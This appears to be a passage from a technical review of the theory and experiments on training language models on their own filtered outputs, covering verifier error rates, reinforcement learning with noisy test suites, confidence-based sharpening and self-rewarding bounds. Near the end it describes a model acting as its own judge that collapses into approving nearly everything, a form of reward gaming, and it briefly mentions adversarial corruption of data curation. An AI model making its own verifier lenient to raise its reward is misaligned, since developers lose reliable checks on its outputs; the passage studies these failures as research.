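The blind spot covers only 1 per cent of the first model's outputs and has little effect for five rounds. But the ratio of correct outputs to blind-spot outputs falls by a tenth each round, and by round 30 the blind spot makes up more than half of what the model produces. A developer who measured a and b only once, at the start, couldn't tell these three filters apart.

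Unlike exact copying, real training on accepted solutions also changes how a model answers other problems. The model then produces new outputs for the filter to check, so even a perfectly consistent filter can keep helping. *Propose, Solve, Verify* (2025) gives some evidence of this. It repeatedly trains a language model on solutions to generated programming problems that pass a formal verifier, a program that checks proofs of correctness. With the total number of problems fixed at 1,000, 2,000 or 4,000, spreading them over more rounds gave a better final model. The extra rounds would not have helped a model that only memorized its accepted solutions.

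### The same boundary in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses a verifier's verdicts a little differently. In the common method GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem. Training then raises the probability of answers that score above the group's average and lowers the probability of the rest, so rejected answers have an influence too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse this method when the verifier makes random mistakes. For one problem, let w be the probability of a wrong answer, s the standard deviation of the scores and η the learning rate. In the simplest case, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer,

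```
dw/dt  =  −η · (a − b)/s · [w(1 − w)]²
```

Everything on the right except a − b is positive, so wrong answers die out if a exceeds b and take over if b exceeds a. The selection recursion has the same boundary. Rad and colleagues call their conclusion "rate, not fate" because the verifier's mistakes slow the learning but don't change where it ends, as long as a exceeds b.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems while flipping the test suites' verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8 per cent of held-out problems before training. Each row below is an average over five runs.

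| a | b | a − b | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |

A verifier only slightly worse than chance destroyed almost all of the model's ability. Part of the drop may be due to the length limit, because answers that exceeded it scored zero, which added false rejections.

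Of the two verifiers with a − b = 0.3, the one that rejected most correct answers but never accepted a wrong one did better. This fits the one-round result that a developer gains more from rejecting wrong answers than from accepting right ones. The equation also predicts this difference, because it divides by s. For a problem that the model solves 13 per cent of the time, it gives this verifier an initial learning speed about 2.3 times that of the other.

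The experiment is stronger evidence for the boundary than for "rate, not fate". Training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the models with noisy verifiers were still behind, so it is unknown whether they would have caught up.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used a larger model, Qwen3 8B, and 374 simple Python problems. They added noise by reversing, with some probability, every test result for a whole group of answers. Up to 20 per cent noise, the average score stayed within 1 percentage point of training with clean tests. The loss was about 2 points at 30 per cent and much larger from 40 per cent. These estimates are rough, and the confidence interval at 20 per cent noise runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better.

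Reversing all of a group's scores reverses the direction of its update. With 30 per cent noise, 70 per cent of updates point the right way and 30 per cent the wrong way, so the average update keeps its direction but has only 40 per cent of the strength it would have without noise. At 50 per cent noise the average update is zero, which is again the point where a = b.

The pattern of mistakes mattered as well as their number. At 10 per cent noise, reversing whole groups gave a best score of 0.891, while flipping individual test results gave 0.854. Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with a language model that predicted their results. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge, against 0.900 with the real tests. They ran each judge only once, and the lower scores could come from more mistakes, repeated mistakes or both. They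 redrew the random noise every time a problem came up, so it corresponds to the "fresh mistakes" column of the first table. A judge that always passes code with the same bug is closer to the blind-spot column, and neither team's random-noise experiments test that case.

### Convergence to the verifier's centre

Right and wrong are too coarse for answers that can be nearly right, and there the loop can settle on something slightly off. Yi and colleagues prove where it settles in linear regression. Their verifier is again the ball of plausible parameters, whose centre θ_c may differ from the true θ*. One round of generating, filtering and refitting moves the estimate from θ_t to

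```
θ_(t+1)  =  T(θ_t) + random error
```

Without a filter, T leaves the estimate where it is and the random errors pile up. With the filter, T is a contraction: it pulls the estimate towards θ_c and multiplies the remaining distance by at most some ρ below 1. If n_j is the number of accepted samples per direction at round j, d the number of coefficients and σ² the noise variance, then

```
E‖θ_t − θ_c‖²  ≤  ρ^(2t) · E‖θ_0 − θ_c‖²  +  dσ² · Σ ρ^(2(t−j)−1) / n_j     (j from 0 to t−1)
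```

The model's starting distance from θ_c shrinks geometrically over the rounds. Each round's random error also shrinks in every later round, so the sum of these errors goes to zero if the accepted sets grow without limit. The model then converges to θ_c, whatever the true value is. The verifier's strictness affects only how fast the model converges.

The bell-curve example from the one-round analysis, where the first model's expected squared error is 0.0100, shows what this does to accuracy. Take the wider interval, which accepts anything within 2 of the verifier's centre. Near the centre, the contraction factor equals the share of variance that remains after the cut, here 0.77. If the centre is a distance B from the true mean and the accepted sets are very large, the squared error after t rounds is roughly

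```
B² · (1 − 0.77^t)²  +  0.77^(2t) · 0.0100
```

The left-hand term is the verifier's bias, which the model gradually takes on, and the other is the first model's own error, which fades.

| Verifier's bias B | After 1 round | 3 rounds | 5 rounds | 10 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0060 | 0.0021 | 0.0008 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.0061 | 0.0029 | 0.0021 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.0065 | 0.0050 | 0.0060 | 0.0086 | 0.0100 |
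| 0.2 | 0.0080 | 0.0137 | 0.0217 | 0.0341 | 0.0400 |

With a bias of 0.1, the error halves in three rounds and then returns to its starting value. With a bias of 0.2, the first round reduces the error, the second cancels that reduction, and the error ends up at four times its original value. Accepting a wide interval made this verifier useful for a single round, but over many rounds it only delays the damage. The loop reduces error in the long run only if the verifier's bias is smaller than the first model's typical error. A developer can tell when the error starts to rise only by testing on real data.

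Even with an unbiased verifier, the error depends on how many samples pass in each round. With 100, the expected squared error levels off at about 0.019, nearly twice the first model's, because by then new random error offsets what the contraction removes. With 10,000, it levels off at about 0.0002. In an unfiltered loop with a constant number of samples per round, the expected squared error has no upper limit.

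The region that the verifier accepts must also have limits on both sides. Yi and colleagues show that if the verifier rejects only values above some ceiling, the estimated mean keeps reaching new lows without bound. Each round cuts off the top of the distribution, which moves the mean down, and no rejection pushes it back up. A rule that might look harmless, such as a maximum length with no minimum, can cause this drift.

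### Two experiments over many rounds

Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and retrained it for 40 rounds on its own output. Their verifier was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones, and they kept the 10% of images it rated most realistic. Without this filter, the images degraded badly. They measured quality by FID, a distance between the statistics of generated and real images, where lower is better. The best filtered model reached an FID of 21.17, compared with 17.56 for a generator trained directly on 60,000 real images.

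That is a large gain from 500 images, but the verifier had trained on all 60,000, and its choices passed some of that information to the generator. Verifiers trained on fewer real images brought smaller gains. With weak verifiers, quality stopped improving early or got worse, as the theory predicts for a biased verifier.

Yi and colleagues kept the best tenth of the images of each digit, rather than the best tenth overall, because otherwise the digits that are easy to draw would have dominated the training set. They attribute the remaining gap partly to the small initial data set and partly to the verifier, which rejected the harder kinds of image too often.

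Yi and colleagues' language experiment ran for 15 rounds with SmolLM2-135M, a very small language model, on one-sentence news summaries. In each round the model summarized the training articles, and the researchers kept the one-eighth of the summaries that shared the most words with the human-written ones. Quality rose in the early rounds and then levelled off, while an unfiltered loop stayed near its starting score. The gain was small, since the full range of overlap scores plotted on their conference poster is only 0.145 to 0.165. One possible reason is that the model always wrote its most probable summary, so the filter never had different summaries of the same article to choose from. Sheen and Zhou found that filtering helps little when outputs vary this little.

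Neither experiment shows a clear rise and fall under a biased verifier. The best evidence for that pattern is still the regression theory and a 60-round simulation in which the estimate settled on the verifier's centre instead of the true value.

### How fast, and with how many samples?

Sheen and Zhou bound the speed of the loop from both sides, with the same oracle, threshold δ and noise τ as in their one-round analysis. The developer retrains all d coefficients on m new queries each round. Let e_t be the model's squared prediction error at generation t. If δ is small enough compared with τ, then

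```
E[e_t]  ≤  (2/9 · (δ/τ)⁴)^t · e_0  +  (a constant) · dδτ/m
```

If δ is a tenth of τ, and that is small enough for the bound to hold, each round divides the inherited error by about 45,000. The number of queries sets a floor on the remaining error, and this floor doesn't rise with more rounds. The bound also requires a large m and a first model whose squared error is at most τ².

The lower bound holds for any threshold:

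```
E[e_t]  ≥  (δ² / (δ² + Cτ²))^(2t) · e_0
```

where C is a constant. When the threshold is loose, the fraction is close to 1 and the error can't fall quickly. Reducing it by a fixed proportion takes a number of rounds of order (δ/τ)², so a threshold ten times the noise needs on the order of a hundred rounds for what a tight one might do in a single round. The verifier here is always centred on the truth. With a biased one, faster convergence would only bring the model to the wrong place sooner.

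Since random error from early rounds fades and error from the last round doesn't, a developer with a limited budget should save most of it for the end. Yang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spend Wisely*, work out the best schedule for a bell curve with mean θ and variance σ². The filter accepts a sample x with probability exp(−x²/2κ²), which is highest at zero. Each round then divides the mean by 1 + σ²/κ², and for a fixed total number of accepted samples the best schedule multiplies the sample size by the same factor each round:

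```
n_t  is proportional to  (1 + σ²/κ²)^t
```

If σ = κ, the mean halves every round and the sample size should double. Suppose the developer can collect 31,000 accepted samples over five rounds. Using 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 leaves a random error with variance 0.000061σ², while using 6,200 in every round leaves 0.000107σ², about three quarters more.

For a broader class of models, Yang and colleagues prove that if the number of accepted samples n stays constant, then however long the loop runs, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the final reward falls short of the best possible by at least a constant times 1/√n. If n grows over the rounds, the shortfall goes to zero, and in the worst case exponential growth takes less compute than any polynomial schedule.

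The schedules were tested on Llama-3-8B with school maths problems at three levels of difficulty, and only solutions with a correct final answer were kept. At the middle level, the model's accuracy began at 35 per cent. It reached at most 41.7 per cent under three schedules with constant sample sizes, at most 40.8 under three with linear growth, and 47.3 under one that doubled the sample size every round. At the easiest level the gap was much smaller, with 65.7 per cent for the doubling schedule and 64.2 for the best alternative. The doubling schedule was selected from several, which may somewhat overstate its advantage.

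More data per round also helped when the verifier was formal. In *Propose, Solve, Verify*, increasing the number of generated problems per round from 1,000 to 32,000 raised accuracy on a set of basic programming problems from 22.3 to 44.3 per cent.

### When the filter has favourites

A filter can also keep some kinds of acceptable output more often than others. Suppose an image model draws cats and dogs equally often, and users keep 90 per cent of the cats and 80 per cent of the dogs. Each round of training on the kept images multiplies the ratio of cats to dogs by 9/8. After 20 rounds, 91 per cent of the images are of cats, and after 40 rounds, 99 per cent are.

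Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, prove a general result of this kind for the case where people pick the outputs they prefer. With unlimited samples, the model converges to the outputs with the highest reward, so expected reward reaches its maximum and diversity collapses. A developer wants this if the reward measures correctness, but it is an unwanted loss of variety if the reward measures taste.

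Reinforcement learning can narrow the range of answers even without such a preference. The plain selection recursion keeps two equally acceptable answers in their original proportions, but in Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the correct approach that starts out most probable eventually displaces the other correct ones, because the updates favour approaches that are already common.

Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, retrained an image generator on CIFAR-10 with a simulated preference for airplanes, and it produced more airplanes each round. They also studied adversarial curation, in which someone deliberately corrupts the selection. Adding real images to the training data moved the mix of classes back towards the real one, but a limited amount of real data was not enough to defend against the attack.

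In the cat-and-dog example, real data limits this loss but doesn't remove the preference, and a small share of real data gives little protection. Suppose that a fixed share λ of every training set is real and half of the real images are dogs. The share of dogs can then never fall below λ/2. It settles at about 29 per cent with 10 per cent real data, and at about 4 per cent with 1 per cent. Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the original model during reinforcement learning, and this has a similar effect in Rad and colleagues' analysis. The penalty prevents total collapse by keeping the share of wrong answers at an intermediate level. That level is below the original model's if a exceeds b but above it if b exceeds a, so a misleading verifier still makes the model worse.

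Outside information can help even if it isn't good everywhere. *Escaping Collapse* (Amin, Babakniya and colleagues, 2025) studies a loop that combines a reliable quality filter with a weak outside source of labels. It compares the loop to boosting, a classic method that combines many classifiers, each only slightly better than chance, into an accurate one. The analogy depends on the filter being reliable, so the result shows how little the labels need to contribute when the filter is sound, but doesn't cover a filter with blind spots.

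### What each guarantee assumes

| Result | Where the loop ends | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Selection recursion | all outputs correct, if a > b | exact fitting; constant a and b; fresh mistakes every round |
| Rad and colleagues | all answers correct, if a > b | small training steps; random mistakes; the model sometimes solves the problem; no penalty for leaving the original model |
| Yi and colleagues | the verifier's centre | a linear model of the right form; a fixed verifier with limits on both sides; accepted sets that grow without limit |
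| Sheen and Zhou | close to the truth | a linear model of the right form; a verifier centred on the truth; a threshold well below the noise; many queries |
| Yang and colleagues | the highest expected reward | growing accepted sets; a smooth training loss; a reward that measures the actual goal |
| Ferbach and colleagues | only the outputs with the highest reward | unlimited samples; a fixed reward |

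The requirement that the model have the right form is hard even to state for language. In linear regression there is a true parameter θ*, and a model's distance from it measures quality. Yi and colleagues point out that language may have no single true model, so "the verifier's centre" is at best a loose description of where a language model would end up.

Fixing the filter also doesn't guarantee that a and b stay constant, because both rates depend on what the model writes. As the obvious mistakes disappear, those that remain are the ones the filter tends to miss, and a/b falls towards 1. Each round then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by a smaller ratio. Suppose the ratio is 3 in the first round, then 2, 1.5 and 1.25, with the excess over 1 continuing to halve each round. Every round still favours correct answers, but the product of all these ratios is only about 14. A model that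 starts at 20 per cent correct would level off at about 78 per cent, however many more rounds the developer ran.

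## What has been proved for filtering by the model's own confidence?

A confidence filter uses only the model's own scores, so it can't add new information about which answers are right, as an answer key does in every round. Even so, models often answer more accurately after training on their most confident outputs. The theorems on confidence filters explain part of this improvement. Most of them guarantee that the model becomes more confident or stays stable, but they assume that its confident answers are right.

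### Where could an improvement come from?

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, make the puzzle precise with the data processing inequality, a theorem by which no computation on data can add information about the data's source. Let X be the task, including whatever determines which answers are correct, and let Z_t be the model at generation t. The mutual information I(X; Z_t) is the amount by which knowing the model reduces uncertainty about the task. If the next model depends on the task only through the current one, then

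```
I(X; Z_(t+1))  ≤  I(X; Z_t)
```

An outside signal S raises the ceiling:

```
I(X; Z_(t+1))  ≤  I(X; Z_t)  +  I(X; S | Z_t)
```

The added term is the information S carries about the task beyond what the current model contains. When S is an answer key, this term is positive as long as the model doesn't contain all the answers.

Li and colleagues count a frozen judge as an outside signal, and argue that a judge that changes along with the model closes the loop again. If the frozen judge is the first model itself, its scores can preserve that model's information or restore what a later model has lost, so the added term can be positive. But everything in such a loop derives from Z_0, so no later model can contain more information about the task than the first one did. New questions from outside would add a little information about what people ask.

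A model can still become more accurate without gaining information. Suppose a model gives the right answer to every question with probability 0.4 and each of six wrong answers with probability 0.1. A successor that always gives the model's most probable answer would be right every time without having learned anything about the task. It would contain less information than the original model, because it would no longer record how likely the alternatives were. Moving probability towards answers that are already likely under the model is called *sharpening*, and it is the main way a confidence filter can improve a model.

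### Sharpening and the coverage condition

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) gives a formal theory of sharpening. In its main case, an answer's score is the logarithm of the probability that the first model gives to the whole text. A language model can easily compute this score for a finished text, but finding the text with the highest score is much harder. The paper shows that this search is NP-hard in the worst case, which means that no known method does it efficiently for every model. The model's scores therefore contain information that its ordinary way of generating text doesn't bring out.

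Suppose a model solves a problem with a shortcut 40 per cent of the time, always in the same words. The other 60 per cent of the time, it works through the problem in full, in one of three equally likely wordings. The shortcut is the most probable text, at 0.4 against 0.2 for each full solution. Greedy decoding, which picks the most likely next word at every step, misses the shortcut because the most likely first word begins a full solution. But ten sampled solutions include the shortcut at least once 99 per cent of the time, and comparing their probabilities identifies it as the most probable.

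Sampling several answers, keeping the most probable one and training on the results is the simplest of the methods that Huang and colleagues analyse. The number of samples it needs depends on how rarely the model writes its own top answer. If y*(x) is the most probable answer to x, a developer needs about 1/p_0(y*(x) | x) attempts to see it once. The *coverage coefficient* averages this over the questions:

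```
C_cov  =  E_x [ 1 / p_0(y*(x) | x) ]
```

The average depends heavily on the questions where the model's top answer has a low probability. If the top answer has probability 0.5 on half the questions and 0.01 on the rest, C_cov is 51, almost all of it from the second half. Long answers also make 1/p_0 large. If the top answer is 100 words long and the model gives each word a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.00003, so 1/p_0 is about 38,000.

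The theorem calls a model sharpened if it gives y*(x) a probability of at least 1 − δ on all but a share ε of the questions. Up to constant factors, the method achieves this with high probability if the developer uses

```
answers per question:   (C_cov / ε) · log(2/δ)
questions:              log|Π| / (δε)
```

Here |Π| is the number of models that training can choose between. The result assumes that one of these models reproduces the distribution of selected answers exactly. With C_cov = 51 and ε = δ = 0.1, the first line is about 1,500 answers per question.

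No method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities can do much better in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that for some sets of models, such a method needs at least on the order of C_cov · log|Π| / ε² samples in total, up to a logarithmic factor. They also describe two ways around this bound. Adapting the number of attempts to each question replaces 1/ε² with 1/ε, and reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can remove the dependence on C_cov when the set of models has a suitable structure.

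These results do not guarantee that y*(x) is correct. Huang and colleagues say that their framework tacitly assumes the most probable answer is useful. In the shortcut example, sharpening raises accuracy from 40 per cent to nearly 100 if only the shortcut is right, and lowers it from 60 per cent to nearly zero if only the full solutions are right. A filter that scored final answers by their share of the votes would choose the full solutions, because they reach the same final answer and have a combined probability of 0.6.

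The experiments mostly support the assumption. Huang and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question from seven models on six tasks. Choosing the most probable answer beat choosing one at random for every model on every task, and often beat greedy decoding. Voting on the final answer generally gave larger gains. In some cases, though, weak models' scores were poor guides to correctness, or the highest-scoring answers were too short to include the necessary reasoning.

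They also report that correct answers had higher probabilities than wrong ones in all the combinations they examined. This pattern could appear even if the scores were useless for choosing between two answers to the same question, because easy questions tend to produce answers that are both probable and correct. The gain over random choice is better evidence that the scores help with that choice, because it compares answers to the same question.

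Training on the selected answers then improved the model itself by some of the gain. The table compares the retrained model's sampled answers with the original model's greedy ones.

| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | competition maths (MATH) | 19.2 ± 2.4% |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | true-or-false logic puzzles (ProntoQA) | 12.5 ± 1.1% |
| Mistral-7B | competition maths (MATH) | 8.9 ± 5.6% |
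| Phi-3.5-Mini | school maths (GSM8K) | 1.8 ± 0.6% |

These are favourable cases, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations in which selection had already worked well and reported the best version of the model from each training run. The theory and the training experiments both cover only one round.

### A frozen scorer over many rounds

Without a filter, self-training has no preferred direction. Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out that when a model trains on exact samples of its own output, the expected update is zero:

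```
Σ_y  p(y) · ∇ log p(y)   =   ∇ Σ_y p(y)   =   ∇ 1   =   0
```

Finite samples still cause random drift, as they do without filtering, but any systematic change must come from selection or from inexact sampling or fitting.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, study how selection by confidence affects the drift. They first prove that the error of recursive training grows exponentially unless there is enough real data. In the regression example the error grows only linearly, because each round just adds fresh noise, but here each round also multiplies the error from earlier rounds.

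Fu and colleagues then let the model filter its own outputs by internal confidence scores, with no outside validation. They derive finite-sample error bounds for this loop, which hold when each round has a limited amount of data. The bounds show that self-verification alone can prevent collapse, even when all the training data are synthetic. They also extend the framework to large language models and characterize the conditions under which recursive training stays stable without losing performance.

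The result doesn't conflict with the argument from information because it is about stability, and a model can avoid getting worse without learning anything new. According to Sumit and colleagues, the filter uses the fixed base model to score several candidate answers per question. The scorer is therefore frozen, and two illustrations, neither from Fu and colleagues' paper, show why that matters.

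In the first case, a model gives four answers to a question with probabilities 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The filter accepts an answer if the first model gave it a probability of at least 0.1. Exact fitting on the accepted answers divides the first three probabilities by 0.95, which gives 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16. This moves 0.05 of the probability, the same share that the filter rejected. As with the answer-checking program that gives the same verdict on an answer every time, this filter has nothing left to reject after one round, so the model doesn't change again.

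Real fitting isn't exact, and this filter doesn't correct errors in the relative probabilities of the answers it accepts. Suppose two accepted answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, and each new model copies their frequencies from 100 accepted samples. The filter passes both answers every time, so their shares change at random, as they would without a filter. After 100 rounds, the standard deviation of the first answer's share is 0.39, so in many loops one of the two answers has nearly disappeared.

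The second illustration is more favourable because the model estimates only one parameter, the mean. The data again come from the bell curve with variance 1, and the model is fitted to 100 real samples in the first round and 100 accepted samples in each later round. A frozen threshold on the first model's probability accepts every sample within a fixed distance of that model's mean, say 2. This is the interval filter from Yi and colleagues' analysis, centred on the first model's estimate, so later estimates contract towards that estimate. The first model's expected squared error of 0.01 remains, and the random errors of later rounds add about 0.02, so the total levels off near 0.03. Without the filter, it would reach 1 by generation 100. A model's own scores can therefore stop errors from building up by keeping later models close to the first.

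### A moving scorer

If the newest model supplies the scores, no fixed reference limits how far the model can drift over generations. Suppose the filter accepts each answer with a probability proportional to the current model's probability for it. If the next model fits the accepted answers exactly, its probabilities are the current ones squared and rescaled to sum to one. Three answers that start at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 have squares of 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. Another round gives 0.87, 0.11 and 0.02.

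The same step occurs in the reinforcement-learning version of sharpening that Huang and colleagues analyse. Training includes a penalty of strength β for moving away from the original model. The ideal result is the original distribution raised to the power 1 + 1/β and rescaled to sum to 1, so when β = 1 the original probabilities are squared and rescaled.

The next table, also an illustration, compares three filters that start from the same model. The first has a frozen hard threshold of 0.25. The second accepts answers in proportion to the first model's probabilities in every round. The third accepts them in proportion to the newest model's probabilities.

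| Round | Frozen threshold | Frozen scores, graded | Moving scores, graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.78, 0.17, 0.05 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 0.98, 0.02, under 0.001 |
| 5 | 0.625, 0.375, 0 | 0.95, 0.04, under 0.01 | over 0.9999, the rest negligible |

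A graded filter keeps sharpening the model even with frozen scores, because it favours the top answer in every round. After t rounds, the ratio between the top two answers' probabilities is (5/3)^(t + 1). With moving scores the exponent is 2^t, because each round's result sharpens the next round's filter. Only the hard threshold with frozen scores stops changing the model while more than one answer is left.

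The numbers are the same whether or not the model's top answer is correct, so the effect on accuracy depends on how often it is. Suppose the top answer is correct on 70 per cent of questions and the second answer is correct on the rest. With moving scores, average accuracy rises from 44 per cent to 53, 64 and 69 over three rounds, and approaches 70 in later rounds. On the 30 per cent of questions where the second answer is correct, the chance of a correct answer falls from 30 per cent to below 2 over the same three rounds. If the top answer were correct on only 30 per cent of questions, average accuracy would start at 36 per cent and fall towards 30.

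### The guarantee for self-rewarding models

A self-rewarding model scores its own answers and trains on those scores, and the updated model then scores the next round. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves a guarantee over many rounds of this process, with the scorer changing each round. In each round, the model answers each of n questions twice, and the difference between the two answers' log-probabilities serves as the difference in reward. Training shifts probability towards the higher-scoring answer, with a penalty for moving away from the current model.

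A single round can fail if the first model is too undecided. Fu and colleagues construct cases in which, after one round, the share of questions where the new model gives its own top answer a probability of one half or less is at least of order

```
√( C_cov · log|Π| / n )
```

where C_cov is the coverage coefficient of the first model. The one-half mark matters because greedy decoding is certain to find the most probable text once that text has more than half the probability. Below that mark it can fail.

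For T rounds they prove an upper bound. With high probability, and leaving out logarithmic factors,

```
share of questions on which p_T(y*_T(x) | x) ≤ 1 − δ

      ≲   1/(γδ√n)  ·  [ 1/√p_min  +  √C_cov / (1 + √(n·p_min))^((T−1)/2) ]
```

Here y*_T(x) is the final model's own top answer. The constant p_min is the lowest probability that any model in the sequence gives to its top answer on any question, and γ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top answer and the runner-up. The bound assumes that both are positive. The term with C_cov shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and Fu and colleagues take this to mean that self-rewarding works because repeated rounds overcome a poor start.

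The bound limits how often the final model is undecided, regardless of whether its answers are correct. A model that always gave the same wrong answer to a question would satisfy it. The contraction in the proof therefore differs from the one an outside verifier creates, because it pulls the model towards internal consistency rather than towards a fixed point outside the model.

The claim about a poor start is also weaker than it looks, because p_min covers the first model as well as the later ones. If the first model gives every top answer a probability of at least p_min, then the average of 1/p_0(y*(x) | x) is at most 1/p_min, so √C_cov can't exceed 1/√p_min. The shrinking term is never the larger of the two, and further rounds can reduce the bound by at most half. Fu and colleagues' formula for the number of rounds needed to make the initial model's influence negligible,

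```
T  ≳  log(p_min · C_cov) / log(1 + √(n·p_min))
```

is then zero or negative. A poor start remains in the bound through p_min. To support their interpretation, p_min would have to cover only the later models, but then the theorem would assume much of the confidence that it is supposed to explain.

The theorem also requires a very weak penalty, with β of order 1/√n. If β = 1/√n and there are 10,000 questions per round, training in each round pushes the model towards roughly the 100th power of its old probabilities. If fitting were exact, an answer that starts out 10 per cent more likely than the runner-up would end up more than 10,000 times as likely, so one round would do nearly all the sharpening.

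The bound requires very large samples when answers are long. For the 100-word answer whose words each have probability 0.9, p_min is about 0.00003 and 1/√p_min is about 194. If γ = δ = 0.1 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about 380 million questions per round. Fu and colleagues prove a version for linear softmax models, in which log-probabilities are linear in the parameters up to a normalizing constant, and leave extending it to full transformers as an open problem.

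### The gap between generating and verifying

Since the theorems take it for granted that confident answers are good, someone has to measure whether they are. *Mind the Gap* (2024) does this with the *generation-verification gap*, the improvement in a model's average score when its own verdicts select or reweight its answers. For a filter that accepts or rejects, this is the verifier gain from the one-round analysis, with the model as its own verifier:

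```
gap  =  c(1 − c)(a − b) / ( c·a + (1 − c)·b )
```

The gap is zero when the model gets everything right or everything wrong, even if a exceeds b, because the filter has nothing to separate. A model with c = 0.5 that accepts 80 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones has a gap of 7 percentage points.

Larger models don't reliably have larger gaps. *Mind the Gap* reports relative gaps on school maths for Alibaba's Qwen-1.5 models. When the models gave their verdicts in a multiple-choice format, the gap rose from −1.6 per cent at 0.5 billion parameters to 7.5 per cent at 7 billion, then fell to −6.1 per cent at 14 billion and was 4.6 per cent at 72 billion. When the models reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict, the gap was close to zero for the smallest model and between 1 and 4 per cent for all the others. The way a developer asks for a model's judgment can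 therefore determine whether the filter is useful or harmful.

A positive gap can still leave many correct answers unused. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain tested two families of frontier models on 86 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. The models produced a correct answer among eight samples far more often than they could identify it by their own judgment. Jain also found that this shortfall grows as models become more capable. An answer key would have identified all the correct answers the models produced, so the shortfall directly measures what a developer loses by relying on the model's own verdicts.

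Over many rounds, training should close the gap, as the model learns to produce the answers that its own verdicts favour. Yifan Sun and colleagues proposed a model of this process in 2025, based on what they call the solver-verifier gap. In its simplest form, let u_s be the model's uncertainty when it solves problems and u_v its uncertainty when it verifies solutions, with lower values better. Both fall at rates proportional to the gap between them:

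```
du_s/dt  =  −α · (u_s − u_v)
du_v/dt  =  −β · (u_s − u_v)
```

In these equations α and β are learning rates, unrelated to the earlier penalty. If solving improves faster than verifying (α > β), the gap shrinks in proportion to e^(−(α−β)t), and u_s approaches a limit:

```
limit of u_s  =  u_s(0)  −  α/(α − β) · ( u_s(0) − u_v(0) )
```

For example, if u_s starts at 0.6 and u_v at 0.4, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.1 per round, the gap falls from 0.2 to 0.03 after five rounds, and u_s approaches 0.35. This limit is below the verifier's starting value because verifying also improves a little. The result fits the common pattern of quick early gains followed by a plateau. But the equations assume a particular way that the gap drives learning, and a developer has to estimate the rates from observed training curves. The developer can then use the equations to extrapolate a plateau from early rounds,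 but not to prove that a particular model will improve.

### When the model judges in words

Many self-training systems ask the model for a verdict instead of using its probabilities. *Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses three checks, adapted from a project on unsolved questions, where no answer key exists. The model first infers the question from its answer and compares that with the original question. It then looks for factual, arithmetic or logical errors, and finally checks whether the answer is complete and solves the problem. Each check runs v times, and a solution enters the training set only if it passes all 3v runs.

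Requiring unanimity makes the filter much stricter, but how much it helps depends on whether the verdicts are independent. Suppose v = 3 and each of the nine verdicts is positive with probability 0.95 for a right answer and 0.6 for a wrong one. If they are independent, a is 0.63 and b is 0.01, so the filter multiplies the odds of a correct answer by more than 60. Now suppose that a tenth of the wrong answers always get positive verdicts. Then b is about 0.11, and the factor drops to about 6. More repetitions would filter out more of the model's random mistakes but not these consistent ones, so b can't fall below 0.1, and they would also reject more of the right answers.

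Training the judge along with the generator adds another risk. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with a single model in both roles, describes an "always-yes collapse", in which the model approves nearly every answer. One cause is that the model tends to overrate the answers it writes most easily. The other is that the two roles share parameters, so an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. With a separate judge, training can raise the reward only by making the generator write answers that the judge already scores highly. In the collapse, both a and b approach 1, and the filter no longer changes the odds. *Soft-SVeRL* found that self-verification could make the model worse at its task unless the training objective counteracted this tendency.

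A judge can also become steadily stricter. Li and colleagues trained one repeatedly on its own earlier outputs and had it infer the grading criteria from each conversation, with no external criteria. The answers it graded stayed the same, but its acceptance rate fell in every round until it rejected nearly everything. Each critique looked reasonable on its own, so someone reading individual verdicts could easily have missed the change. It was visible because the answers were fixed. A developer can use the same test on any judge that keeps being trained, since its verdicts on unchanged answers should not drift steadily in one direction.

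## When does a confidence filter make errors permanent?

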